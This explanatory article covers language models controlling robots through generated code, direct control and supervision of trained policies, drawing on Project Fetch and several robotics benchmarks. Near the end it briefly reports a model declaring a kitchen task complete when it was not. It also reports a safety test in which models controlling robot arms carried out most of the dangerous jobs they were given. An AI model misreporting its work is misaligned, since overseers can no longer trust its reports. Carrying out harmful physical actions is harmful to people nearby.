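# AI-written code that controls machines, and the gap in robotic dexterity

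## How a language model's text becomes the motion of a machine

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, including working program code. Most modern machines run on code, so a model trained on text can control a robot. A person types an instruction in English, the model writes a program, and the program moves the motors. Researchers have done this with robot arms, four-legged "robot dogs", laboratory equipment and other machines. The same models do much worse at fine handwork such as tying a knot, partly because of the way their text is turned into motion.

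The language model usually works inside software that lets it write programs, run them, read the results and revise them. The model and this software together are called a *coding agent*, and the software alone is called the *harness*. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples of harnesses. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels among a harness's parts.

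### One instruction, from English to torque

For *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models at the AI company Anthropic on simulated kitchen tasks, with instructions such as "put the plate on the stove". The robot is a Franka Panda, an arm on a fixed base with seven joints and a gripper. It has seven degrees of freedom, one for each independent way it can move, and the gripper is its end effector, the working end of the arm.

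A model could answer the instruction with ten lines of Python:

```python
plate_pos, _, _ = get_object_pose("plate")
stove_pos, _, _ = get_object_pose("stove")
grasp_pos, grasp_quat = sample_grasp_pose("plate")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(grasp_pos, grasp_quat, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(grasp_pos + (0, 0, 0.25), grasp_quat)
release_pos = stove_pos + (grasp_pos - plate_pos) + (0, 0, 0.05)
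goto_pose(release_pos, grasp_quat, z_approach=0.1)
open_gripper()
```

The program is an illustration, not a recorded output, but its functions are real. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave these functions to language models that had to write programs for tasks such as stacking cubes. Each is a *primitive*, a ready-made function that a programmer can call without knowing how it works.

Quite a lot goes on inside `get_object_pose`. The robot's camera delivers a colour image and a depth image, which holds the distance to every pixel. A segmentation network called SAM 3 takes the word "plate" and marks the pixels that belong to the plate. Ordinary geometry does the rest. For a pixel in column u and row v, at depth z, the position relative to the camera is

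x = (u − c_x) · z / f_x  and  y = (v − c_y) · z / f_y,

where c_x and c_y mark the centre of the image and f_x and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels. A point 100 columns right of centre and one metre away, seen through a lens with a focal length of 500 pixels, lies 20 centimetres to the right. One matrix multiplication then converts camera coordinates into room coordinates.

`sample_grasp_pose` works out where the hand should go. It runs another trained network, Contact-GraspNet, which takes the depth image and the plate's pixels and returns candidate hand positions and orientations, each with a confidence score. Most plates are wider than a small gripper can open, so the gripper will probably have to pinch the rim.

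The next four lines open the gripper, move it to the grasp position by way of a point 10 centimetres short, close it, and lift it 25 centimetres. The only real arithmetic the model had to do comes next. The gripper holds the plate by the rim, so moving the gripper to the middle of the stove would put the plate off to one side. The term `grasp_pos - plate_pos` is the offset from the plate's centre to the gripper, and adding it puts the plate's centre over the stove's. The final 0.05, which is a guess, sets the release height at five centimetres above the stove's centre point.

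So far the program has only specified positions in the room, such as "5 centimetres above the stove", but a robot arm moves by turning its joints. `goto_pose` calculates joint angles that put the hand in the required position and orientation, then sends them to the arm. This calculation is called *inverse kinematics*. Position and orientation take three numbers each, so the arm's seven joints have to satisfy six conditions. There are usually many solutions, just as a person can keep a hand still on a table while swinging the elbow, and the solver has to choose one. The CaP-X version repeats its search until the angles stop changing, up to 15 times, and returns one angle for each joint.

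At the bottom sits a controller, which turns angles into torque, the turning force at each joint. Franka's documentation describes a built-in "joint impedance" controller for this job. In its textbook form such a controller treats each joint as a spring with a damper:

τ = K · (q_wanted − q_measured) − D · (joint speed).

The further the joint is from its wanted angle q_wanted, the more torque the motor applies, and the damping term D keeps the joint from overshooting. On the real arm this loop runs 1,000 times a second, and the arm returns joint positions, torques and contact signals at the same rate, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. A program that sends commands directly to the loop has under 300 microseconds per cycle for its calculations. If it sends nothing for 20 milliseconds, the arm stops with an error.

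### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

In robotics, a *policy* is anything that turns what a robot senses into its next action. The ten lines above are a policy, and so is a trained network. Berman and colleagues sort the possible connections into four types, which differ mainly in where the policy comes from.

In *direct control*, the language model is the policy. It receives camera images and force readings from the gripper, outputs seven numbers that specify one small movement, then receives the result and outputs the next movement. Nobody has to build anything beforehand, but every movement requires a full reply from the model.

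The second way is to write a program, as above. The field's name for it is *code as policy*.

The model can also train a policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The model writes the reward function, for instance a score that rises as the plate gets closer to the stove, and chooses the network and the training schedule. The training runs in simulation, and the trained network then controls the robot without the model.

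Finally, the language model can supervise an existing policy. For an arm, this is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network trained on robot data that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. In the Anthropic tests, the VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. For a robot dog, the existing policy is a trained gait, which moves the legs according to the forward speed and turning rate that the language model sends.

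These approaches overlap. The plate program is code, but two of its primitives rely on trained networks, and much of what looks like the language model's skill may come from those networks. How much is a question for the later tests of robot-arm programming.

### Why the model writes the loop instead of sitting inside it

A language model is too slow to directly control a machine that can fall over, though direct control is roughly how people picture a robot with a mind.

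Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. They put language models without extended reasoning at 0.2 to 0.4 replies a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is too slow by a factor of 200 to 400. A body in free fall drops 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so a collapsing robot dog would reach the floor in about a tenth of the time the fastest reply takes.

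Those figures are rough and probably understate the shortfall. The Anthropic team did not formally study latency, but in its logs text-only replies took 2 to 8 seconds, replies to images 5 to 15, and replies after heavy reasoning typically 15 to 60. At 15 seconds a reply, the shortfall exceeds 1,200. The team could measure direct control of legged robots only by pausing the simulator while the model composed each reply, which is impossible with a real robot. It left the simulator running for the arm, because an arm on a fixed base can wait for the next reply.

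The model can avoid this delay by writing a program before the robot starts to move. In the Anthropic tests, the model typically wrote a function, `controller(obs) -> action`, that takes sensor readings and returns a motor command. To balance a pole, such a function may need only two multiplications, one for the angle of lean and one for how fast that angle is changing, which a computer does in microseconds. The model can take a minute to write the function, which then runs at whatever rate the robot needs without waiting for further replies from the model.

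This leaves several control loops running at different speeds. A *closed loop* measures the result of each action and uses it to correct the next one. The spring-like controller in the arm does this every millisecond. A balancing function forms a second loop around that controller and repeats perhaps every hundredth of a second. The coding agent's loop is the slowest. The agent runs a program, reads the printed output and error messages, and writes a better version seconds or minutes later.

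The plate program measures the plate only once, at the start. If the plate slips out of the gripper during the lift, the program still continues to the stove and performs the placing motion with an empty gripper. A check after the lift would catch this, and coding agents in the CaP-X tests did write such checks, with a branch that tried the grasp again when a cube had not left the table. But someone has to think of the check beforehand, because when something goes wrong faster than the model can reply, only code that already exists can handle it.

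### Code as Policies, 2022

Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google named the method in *Code as Policies* (2022), which addressed a weakness of the language-model planners of the time: they chose steps from a fixed list of skills. Such a planner could move a can of Coke a bit to the right only if someone had already built a skill such as "move a bit right". A program can instead grip the can, read the gripper's position, add 0.1 to one coordinate and move there.

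The model was Codex, which was then the name of an OpenAI model, not a harness. The prompt contained a few import lines to show which functions existed, some examples of instructions with matching code, and the new instruction as a comment at the end. The model continued the text. When the resulting program called a function that did not exist, the system prompted the model to write that function too, and repeated this until every function was defined. Filling in missing functions this way raised the best model's pass rate on 37 robot-themed coding problems from 81% to 95%. Before running any code, the system rejected programs with import statements, certain special variable names, or calls to `exec` or `eval`, but these checks would not have stopped a program from driving the arm into the table.

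Success rates exist only for simulated tests, in which one arm worked with ten coloured blocks and ten bowls, with 50 trials per task. On multi-step jobs such as putting blocks into matching bowls, the programs succeeded 97% of the time when the prompt had covered that kind of instruction and 80% when both the instruction and its details were new. On tasks with exact geometry, such as laying blocks in a diagonal line, the figures were 89% and 62%. CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, succeeded 97% of the time on the familiar geometric tasks but about 0% on the new ones. This comparison was the strongest argument for the method in 2022, though it supported the method's ability to generalise more than its skill.

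Liang and colleagues demonstrated the method on real robots but reported no success rates for these demonstrations. One arm drew shapes, another moved plastic toys about a table, and a wheeled robot fetched things in a kitchen. The toy-moving arm had a suction gripper and a scripted pick-and-place primitive, so the generated code never had to specify how to hold anything. The group acknowledged that the programs could do only what the primitives allowed, that the instruction "build a house with the blocks" was likely too hard, and that there was no way to tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

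CaP-X, a later paper by Fu and colleagues, criticizes early systems for relying on hand-made functions and names `stack_objs_in_order` as one. The example is slightly unfair, since the model in the 2022 paper wrote that function itself. But the model built it on `put_first_on_second`, a primitive that humans had supplied and that handled all physical contact with the objects.

### What dexterity adds

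*Dexterity* is skilled handling of objects through controlled contact, force and finger or gripper movement. Most of the plate program doesn't require it. While the arm moves through the air, the program has to control little besides position, and the hand can stray five millimetres from its path without doing harm as long as it hits nothing.

When the arm touches something, an error in position becomes a force. Sample code in Franka's documentation sets the stiffness of the hand to 2,000 newtons per metre. If the stove is slightly taller than the program's five-centimetre guess allows for, so that the target lies 5 millimetres inside the metal, the arm presses down with 10 newtons. At 2 centimetres it presses with 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram bag. By default the Franka arm treats such a push as a collision and stops, so anyone who wants it to press on things has to raise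 the force thresholds first.

The gripper must also squeeze hard enough for friction at its two fingers to carry the plate's weight. Each finger must press with a force of at least weight / (2μ), where μ is the friction coefficient. A half-kilogram plate weighs about 5 newtons, so with μ at 0.3 each finger must press with about 8 newtons, and a wet plate needs more. No camera image contains μ, and `close_gripper` takes no argument for force, so the model could not have set the force even if it had known the right value.

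People solve this by touch, feeling the plate start to slide and tightening their grip. A camera works worst at that moment because the fingers block its view. The Franka arm estimates outside forces from the torque in its joints. Its makers warn that these estimates can be inaccurate, and the ten lines of code never read them.

The first line of the program does not work for soft materials. Six numbers can describe a plate's position and orientation, but a rope changes shape every time someone touches it. `get_object_pose("rope")` would return a single position and orientation whether the rope was coiled or half knotted, and everything the program computes afterwards depends on that result.

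Fu and colleagues concede in CaP-X that program control "remains brittle" when a task needs continuous feedback through contact, as insertion and pouring do. They suggest a hybrid in which a program directs the task and a VLA handles the contact. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and physical execution, which is continuous and partly random. That explanation seems only partly right, because the spring law in the Franka arm is also code, and it handles contact a thousand times a second. Liang and colleagues had a model write a controller of that type in 2022. Code can handle contact when somebody knows the rule for calculating the next push from the sensor reading. The rule for a spring fits on one line, but nobody has a short rule for a shoelace.

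## Programming a robot dog: Anthropic's Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight of its employees to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, and let only four use Claude, its language model. In June 2026 the company published results from a second round, in which Claude did the programming alone. Both rounds used a real Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot with a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) that measures distances, and twelve leg joints.

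The Go2 robot dog comes with a ready-made gait, so nobody had to program it to walk. Project Fetch instead tests connecting a laptop to the robot, reading its sensors, finding the ball and steering.

### The first round: four people with Claude, four without

The volunteers were researchers and engineers without much robotics experience, although a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions in high school, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four. One team worked with Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, and the other had only the internet and one another. The teams had one day in a warehouse, and the goal was always to get the ball back to a patch of artificial grass.

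The teams first used the manufacturer's hand controller, then controlled the dog with a program they had written, and finally tried to write a program that would make the dog fetch the ball without anyone steering. These three stages included eight tasks in total. The last column of the table gives the results of the 2026 round.

| Task | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
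|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the ball with the hand controller | finished | finished, faster | not tested |
| 2. Connect to the camera | finished, after a hint | finished, faster | finished |
| 3. Connect to the lidar | finished near the end of the day | finished, faster | finished |
| 4. Write a program for steering the dog by hand | finished, faster | finished | finished |
| 5. Fetch the ball using that program | finished | finished | not timed |
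| 6. Track the dog's position | finished, faster | finished | finished |
| 7. Detect the ball | not finished | finished | finished |
| 8. Fetch the ball with nobody steering | not finished | not finished | not finished |

The team with Claude finished seven tasks and the other team finished six. Both teams finished four programming tasks (tasks 2, 3, 4 and 6), which took a total of 181 minutes with Claude and 361 without, according to the follow-up paper, also titled *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). The team with Claude spent another 83 minutes on detecting the ball.

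All of that advantage came from connecting to the dog's camera and lidar. The team without Claude was faster at writing the steering program and at tracking the dog's position, so the connection work must account for slightly more than the 180-minute difference between the teams. There are several ways to connect to a Go2, and some of the many instructions online are wrong. The team without Claude believed a wrong one, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, and the difference would presumably have been larger if they hadn't. On the other hand, once the camera worked, one member stayed on the lidar until near the end of the day while the other three moved on, so part of the 361 minutes was probably one person's time.

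Claude's help also had drawbacks. The team with Claude took longer to write its steering program, though the result was better because the driver saw live video from the dog, while the other team steered by occasional still images. For position tracking, the team with Claude had a nearly working solution about as soon as its rivals, but the coordinates were flipped. It switched to a teammate's quite different method, failed with that, and returned to fix the original bug. The team wrote 10,309 lines of code that day, against 1,136 for the other. Anthropic concedes that some of this was arguably a distraction. One member got the dog to do push-ups on a typed command, which was not one of the eight tasks.

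The same team nearly ran its dog into the other team. Its program, most of which Claude had written, made the dog walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, and the other team was sitting at a table less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic reasonably blames the team's arithmetic, but the command was also open loop, meaning it ran for a set time regardless of what was in front of the robot. The plate program in the previous section had the same weakness but posed less risk to people nearby.

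By the end of the day, the team's dog could find the ball, walk to it and move it, but could not bring it back. Anthropic had given the team a green ball, so the team trained its detector to look for green balls, but the detector struggled when the ball lay on green artificial grass.

*Can AI Program a Robot Dog?*, which appears to be an automated write-up of Anthropic's video, reports that the first task took about seven minutes with Claude and ten without. It also reports that the Claude team had its steering program about two and a quarter hours into the second stage, and was perhaps an hour and a half short of a dog that fetched by itself. These figures may be unreliable, because the write-up also attributes the faster first task to Claude. Anthropic says the team did not use Claude for that task and was faster because it had the only standalone controller, while the other team had to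 download a phone app.

The experiment had only two teams, so a single bad web page could heavily affect the result, and it seems to have done so. The volunteers were also unusual in that all eight used Claude every day at work. The four who had to work without it said the day felt strange, and some said their own coding no longer felt as sharp. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less used to AI. The experiment is decent evidence that Claude helped beginners connect to an unfamiliar robot, but the factor of two could easily have been different with eight other people.

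### The second round: Claude alone

Before the warehouse day, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks without people. It could not, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot dog, as the team without Claude later did.

For the second round, Ilie and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times in Claude Code at maximum reasoning effort. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 finished the four shared tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the human team with Claude and 38 times faster than the team without it. Including ball detection, it averaged 12 minutes 7 seconds, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude. The model was at least ten times faster on every task that at least one human team had finished.

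Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, roughly as many as the team without Claude and a tenth as many as the team with it. The job evidently didn't need 10,000 lines, and most of the extra code in 2025 probably came from four people following separate ideas, each with an assistant that could write quickly. Much of Opus 4.7's code worked on the first try. Its clearest mistake was choosing an outdated algorithm for detecting the ball. It found a way around the problem, but Ilie and colleagues think the mistake is why one of the three detection runs took much longer than the others. Otherwise the times varied little.

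Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time. According to a footnote in the post on *Project Fetch*'s second round, the company also tried Claude Mythos Preview, but the test set-up and the way it was running that model ruled out a fair comparison.

The speed-up is large enough to be convincing despite a good deal of doubt about the design, but the exact ratios are less informative than they seem. The human times come from beginners on their first day with the robot, and nobody timed an expert on the same tasks. The researcher's one physical job, plugging the laptop into the dog, may also have helped Opus 4.7. The 2025 teams lost most of their time working out how to connect, and having the laptop already plugged in rules out some of the wrong ways to do it. Opus 4.7 still had to choose among several ways to access the sensors through software, which Ilie and colleagues say it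 did quickly.

Anthropic also ran and judged both rounds, using its own model, so it has an interest in the result. But it is easy to check whether a camera connection delivers pictures, which leaves less room for generous scoring than a rating of quality would. A more serious problem is that the Go2 is a poor test of Anthropic's 2025 claim that models would soon be able to work with unfamiliar hardware. Many people have already written about how to connect to this robot. Choosing the right instructions from many contradictory ones is useful, and it is most of what an amateur does with a new robot, but it is closer to ordinary software integration than to robotics.

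Three runs on one robot also provide little evidence about rare failures. Physical trials take time to set up. For *Project Pilot*, a later test with a flying drone by Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs, Andon Labs rebuilt each task in simulation so that it could repeat them easily.

### Why the ball still did not come back

Opus 4.7 failed at the eighth task, fetching a ball, as the people had. The robot dog has no gripper, so it has to push the ball back to the start. Its program must find the ball, work out where it lies relative to the patch of grass, walk the dog round to the far side, and push. Claude's program got the dog into position behind the ball but then pushed the ball with too little control.

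The push is difficult because a small error in where the dog touches the ball can send it well off course. Suppose the ball is 40 centimetres across and the dog touches it 3 centimetres to one side of the line through its centre. If the contact is smooth, the force points from the place of contact to the centre, so the ball leaves at an angle of arcsin(3/20), or about 9 degrees, and is about 60 centimetres off course after four metres. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiment, but a walking robot's body sways with every step, so 3 centimetres is not a large error for it.

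So one push will rarely be enough, and the program has to correct the path of a ball that is already moving. If the ball rolls at half a metre per second, and the program and the legs together take half a second to respond, the ball will be 25 centimetres from where the camera last saw it, which is more than its own radius. The dog must therefore aim at where the ball will be. It also has to get behind the ball again, on a new line, and it may lose sight of the ball on the way round because the Go2's camera faces forward. A harder push moves the ball further, but any error also sends it further off course.

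People managed this with the hand controller after some practice. They worked in a closed loop, nudging the ball gently, watching whether it went astray, and using the error from one command to adjust the next. Claude had to write a program that did the same, with a rule for setting the dog's next speed and turn from the ball's position and motion. Claude's usual way of finding its coding mistakes is probably less help here than it was with the sensors. A failed connection produces an error message that often names the fault. But when a ball rolls off to the left, the program may have misjudged the ball's position or speed, or the dog's heading, and the camera picture looks much the same in each case.

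One of Anthropic's researchers, who had more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers, wrote a program that made the dog fetch the ball by itself, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think it "very likely" that current versions of Claude could succeed too, given more time and extra supporting software. That forecast may well be right, but in the tests they ran, the dog could still move the ball but not bring it back. Ten months of progress had made the preparation about twenty times faster, but the dog got only roughly as far as it had by the end of the day with the team that used Claude.

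The ball was also the only object the dog had to handle in Project Fetch, and it was easy to handle because it was light and on a flat floor. The task didn't require controlling the forces in the legs, since the gait took care of them. When Berman and colleagues had models control the joints of the same type of robot directly, the models mostly failed.

*Project Pilot* suggests that constant correction is not by itself the obstacle. In one of its tasks, a drone has to follow a walking person. A detector draws a box around the person in each video frame, and the program flies the drone to keep the box in the middle of the picture and the distance steady. On a real drone, a program by Claude Fable 5, a newer model than Opus 4.7, followed a person more closely than the reference program, which Andon Labs' staff had written with the help of coding agents. However, the same model could not get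 the drone from room to room, and flew it into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

Following a person and pushing a ball both require a program that repeatedly checks the target's position and corrects the machine's movement. If the drone turns too far, the box around the person shifts to one side of the picture, and the next command brings it back. The drone never touches the person, so its mistake doesn't change where they walk. The dog can only correct the ball's path by hitting the ball again, and each slightly wrong hit creates a new error for the program to correct.

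## One model on several robot bodies

Project Fetch tested Claude on one robot dog, which Claude controlled by writing programs. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman et al., July 2026) connected twelve language models to several simulated robots and varied the type of connection.

| Simulated body | Tasks | How the model controls it | Attempts per model and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, one-legged hopper, pinball flippers | balance, hop, keep a ball in the air | direct control, code, reinforcement learning | 35 |
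| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints | stand up, balance, walk (code only) | direct control, code, reinforcement learning | 35 |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints | stand up, balance | direct control, code, reinforcement learning | 35 |
| Franka Panda arm with 7 joints | 40 kitchen tasks | direct control, supervising a VLA | 200 |
| Franka Panda arm with 7 joints | 3 new kitchen tasks | supervising a VLA | 36 |
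| Unitree Go2 with a trained gait | 11 navigation tasks | speed and turning commands | 100 |

Except in the arm tests, the simulator paused until the model replied, so the results for legged robots show what these models could do if they replied fast enough.

Berman and colleagues call this set of tests Embody and average most of the results into one score per model. The scores range from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The average leaves out the navigation tasks, and it would change if the set contained more humanoids and fewer pendulums, so the separate results are more informative.

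Because Anthropic designed the tests and made six of the twelve models, the study is better evidence of progress from one Claude model to the next than of how Claude compares with its rivals, even though every model got the same prompts and scoring code. Small differences in score are also mostly noise, since a model whose true success rate is 50% will usually succeed 12 to 23 times in 35 attempts. Anthropic reran some tests with 50 attempts for a closer comparison, but only for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

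### Pendulums, pinball and legs

Pendulums and hoppers are standard exercises in robotics courses, so a model's training data may include working solutions. To avoid this problem, Berman and colleagues invented a game called TwinFlipper, in which the model controls two pinball flippers and earns points for the time the ball spends high in the air without touching anything. Slamming the ball upwards earns some points, but gentle, controlled bounces earn more.

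Every model played TwinFlipper badly under direct control. The programs they wrote played it better, and newer Claude models ended up with better programs than older ones. On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, first attempts were about equally good across models, with the old Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead. The newer models usually did better only later, after reading how an attempt had failed and changing the program. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, since many of its first pendulum attempts already worked well.

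Balancing the robot dog means setting the torque at twelve joints while the feet press on the ground. Programs by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did this for nearly two seconds. Berman and colleagues count that as stable balance, which seems fair, because a limp dog would be on the floor in about a quarter of a second. But such a short run is weak evidence that the dog would still be standing a minute later. Only a few models achieved robust balance on the first attempt. The researchers reset the robot after each fall, but on a real robot each fall could break something.

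Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote balancing programs about as good as Claude's, but did far worse than Claude when they had to choose the motor commands themselves. Knowing a rule for balance evidently differs from applying it to twelve joints in every reply. Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced by direct control but could not make it stand up. It never got the dog up when the starting positions included lying on its back.

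No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed pose by any method. The models did somewhat better at keeping it upright, and the Claude models improved at this between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7. Unlike balancing, which requires holding only one posture, standing up takes a sequence of postures in which the robot pushes off with different parts of its body. Each change of contact changes which torques will work.

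Newer models still struggle to generate whole-body motion. In September 2026, the Galbot team tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on a simulated obstacle course in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. The model specified how the robot's body should move, and a trained controller tried to follow. The robot didn't reach the goal in any of five attempts, although it became steadier and got further over the series. Thirty seconds of motion took 250 replies from the model, averaging 40 seconds each, so the simulator was paused for nearly three hours in total.

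Astra did better when it could leave more of the movement to trained controllers. It beat the published results of three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks. Berman and colleagues had similarly found in July that models made progress with the hardest bodies only if a trained policy handled the physics.

### An arm that cannot find the plate

The arm doesn't have to balance, so its errors come mostly from misjudging where things are and how to hold them. The model got no coordinates for any object, so it had to find the plate in the camera image, move the gripper to it, and grasp, carry and release it.

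Under direct control, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of their attempts, with Mythos Preview doing best at 11 out of 200. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4 and 4.1. It also touched and grasped more than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and had to adjust more. A high rate of touching can therefore partly reflect repeated mistakes and corrections.

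Berman and colleagues added a cursor, a red X that the model could move around the picture from the gripper's camera. The model could look up which object lay under the X and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, or from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts. Every other model also improved considerably.

Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects barely helped, though they contain much the same information as the cursor provides, but for the whole picture. Berman and colleagues think the signal was too diffuse. A depth map shows distance as a colour, which the model has to convert into a number, while the cursor returns the number for the one point that matters. However, the cursor probably gets perfect readings from the simulator, while a real arm would have to rely on a depth camera and a recognition network, which make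 errors.

The researchers also replaced the pictures with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they must have been getting little exact spatial detail from the pictures. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were evidently getting something from the pictures that a good description leaves out, though they could not yet see well enough to grasp a plate reliably.

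Longer reasoning did not make up for this. In the arm tests, it made no major difference to the Claude models, and across all models it seemed to do more harm than good. On the pendulum and the hopper, newer models got worse with a larger reasoning budget, possibly because they overcomplicated a simple problem. In the leg tests, only GPT-5.4 gained significantly from extra reasoning.

That finding is already dated. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) tested six newer models on the same simulated arm in October, using ten longer tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. At their best settings, GPT-6 Astra completed 44% of its 100 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 43%. More reasoning generally helped, though how much varied by model. The models placed objects fairly well but had more trouble with exact arrangements and tasks with many steps. In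 one failed attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task complete after putting a ketchup bottle in the basket and leaving the soup on the table.

Better models explain part of the rise from 5.5% to 44%, but the set-up also changed. In the October test, the model gave a target position and software moved the gripper there in a straight line, covering about half a second of motion per reply. Anthropic's models had to specify each small movement while the simulator kept running. The October prompt also gave practical advice, such as lifting a grasped object a few centimetres and checking that it had risen. One model had succeeded five times as often with Anthropic's cursor as without it, so a better interface could account for much of the rise.

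*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), another October study of Astra, found that the model used depth information and corrected its movements after touch readings. How well it did so again depended on how the researchers presented these signals.

### Overruling a trained policy

In Anthropic's supervision tests, the language models reviewed each movement that a VLA called MolmoAct proposed. Every language model completed far more of the 40 standard kitchen tasks this way than by direct control, but all of them did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone.

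The models lost these points by rejecting good advice. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often. On the standard tasks, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed more of MolmoAct's proposals than any other model. Berman and colleagues counted a proposal as followed only if the model passed on all seven numbers unchanged, so a harmless adjustment counted the same as a complete change of direction.

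A language model that can improve a poor VLA by overruling it may make a good one worse. For example, suppose 950 of a VLA's 1,000 proposed movements are good, and the language model rejects 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It then rejects 40 bad proposals and 95 good ones, so 70% of its corrections replace a movement that was fine. If only 500 of the proposals are good, the same model rejects 400 bad ones and 50 good ones, and only 11% of its corrections are mistaken.

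Berman and colleagues tested how the models handle a poor VLA by giving them three new tasks, set in familiar kitchen scenes, that MolmoAct could not complete alone. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 correctly rejected many more of MolmoAct's proposals than they had when it was competent. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed its proposals about as often as before, so they were probably not judging them at all. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, but a single success was enough for that because MolmoAct had scored zero. Only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the new tasks. These results are promising but preliminary, since each model made only 36 attempts.

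According to the study's summary, the best supervisors "now close most of the gap" to MolmoAct working alone on familiar tasks, but the detailed results describe every model as "substantially worse". By either account, MolmoAct without a language model was the better choice for those 40 tasks.

GPT-6 Astra has since been a better supervisor. The Galbot team had it review movements proposed by π0.5, a widely used VLA, in three sets of ten simulated tasks, with five attempts per task.

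| Test | VLA alone | Astra, direct control | Astra supervising the VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo: two arms, including folding and building | about 16% success | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab: one arm, mostly picking and placing | 36% success | 98% | 92% |
| Robot hands with fingers | 44.2 points out of 100 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

In the robot-hand tests, all three methods started from the same situations, and supervision scored at least as well as the VLA on every task. Astra changed only 12% of the movements, most often after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement. This is probably the best division of work for now, because the VLA supplies skilled finger motion that Astra cannot produce, and Astra redirects the VLA when something has gone wrong. But when an object fell into a position that the VLA could not deal with, Astra had to find a new grasp itself and sometimes failed.

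The RoboDojo comparison is less reliable. The 16% comes from other people's published runs, which the team reweighted to match its tasks. Six of the ten tasks came from the group on which π0.5 had done worst, so a supervisor had many errors to correct.

On RoboLab, Astra did best without a VLA, although three successes out of 50 are too few to show whether direct control works better than supervision. The VLA had no training on those tasks, and Astra may have wasted effort correcting its poor proposals.

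A VLA has also struggled with real arms. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, gave models five dangerous jobs, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, to see whether they would refuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, both controlling the arms directly. MolmoAct2, a newer VLA in the MolmoAct series, completed 6 of 71. Those jobs are unlikely to resemble a VLA's training data, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on familiar work.

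One way to avoid needless overruling is to assign whole tasks instead of reviewing every movement. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated housework contest. The entry assigned 14 tasks to an agent based on Astra, which could solve some tasks that the entry's trained policy had failed.

Another approach, described in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), lets the supervisor reword the VLA's instruction but not directly change its movements. A statistical method called conformal prediction limits how often the rewording does harm. That limit is guaranteed only for situations like those used to set it, so it may not hold in an unfamiliar kitchen.

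### Keeping track of where the robot is

In the navigation tests, a trained gait moved the robot dog's legs, and the model steered using occasional pictures from the forward camera. The eleven tasks included getting through a maze, walking home after the coloured markers disappeared, and noticing that something was distorting the commands.

Mythos Preview scored 54 points out of 100 at its best setting, while Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40. Reasoning mattered more here for Mythos Preview, whose score fell to 40 at the lowest adaptive setting, but it made little difference for the Opus models.

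The most useful aid was a compass, a line of text that gave the dog's heading in degrees. It raised the score of every configuration the team tested. Without it, the model has to estimate the heading from its past turns and the latest picture, and any error takes the dog further off course as it walks. An error of 10 degrees puts the dog about 1.7 metres off course after 10 metres.

Adding a crosshair to the centre of the camera image or a coloured depth overlay had little effect, though the overlay slightly lowered the stronger models' scores. Replacing the forward view with one from behind and above the robot dog lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points but raised Mythos Preview's by 10.7. Mythos Preview could apparently use a view of the dog's own position, but a third-person camera is easy to add in a simulator and awkward to add to a real robot dog.

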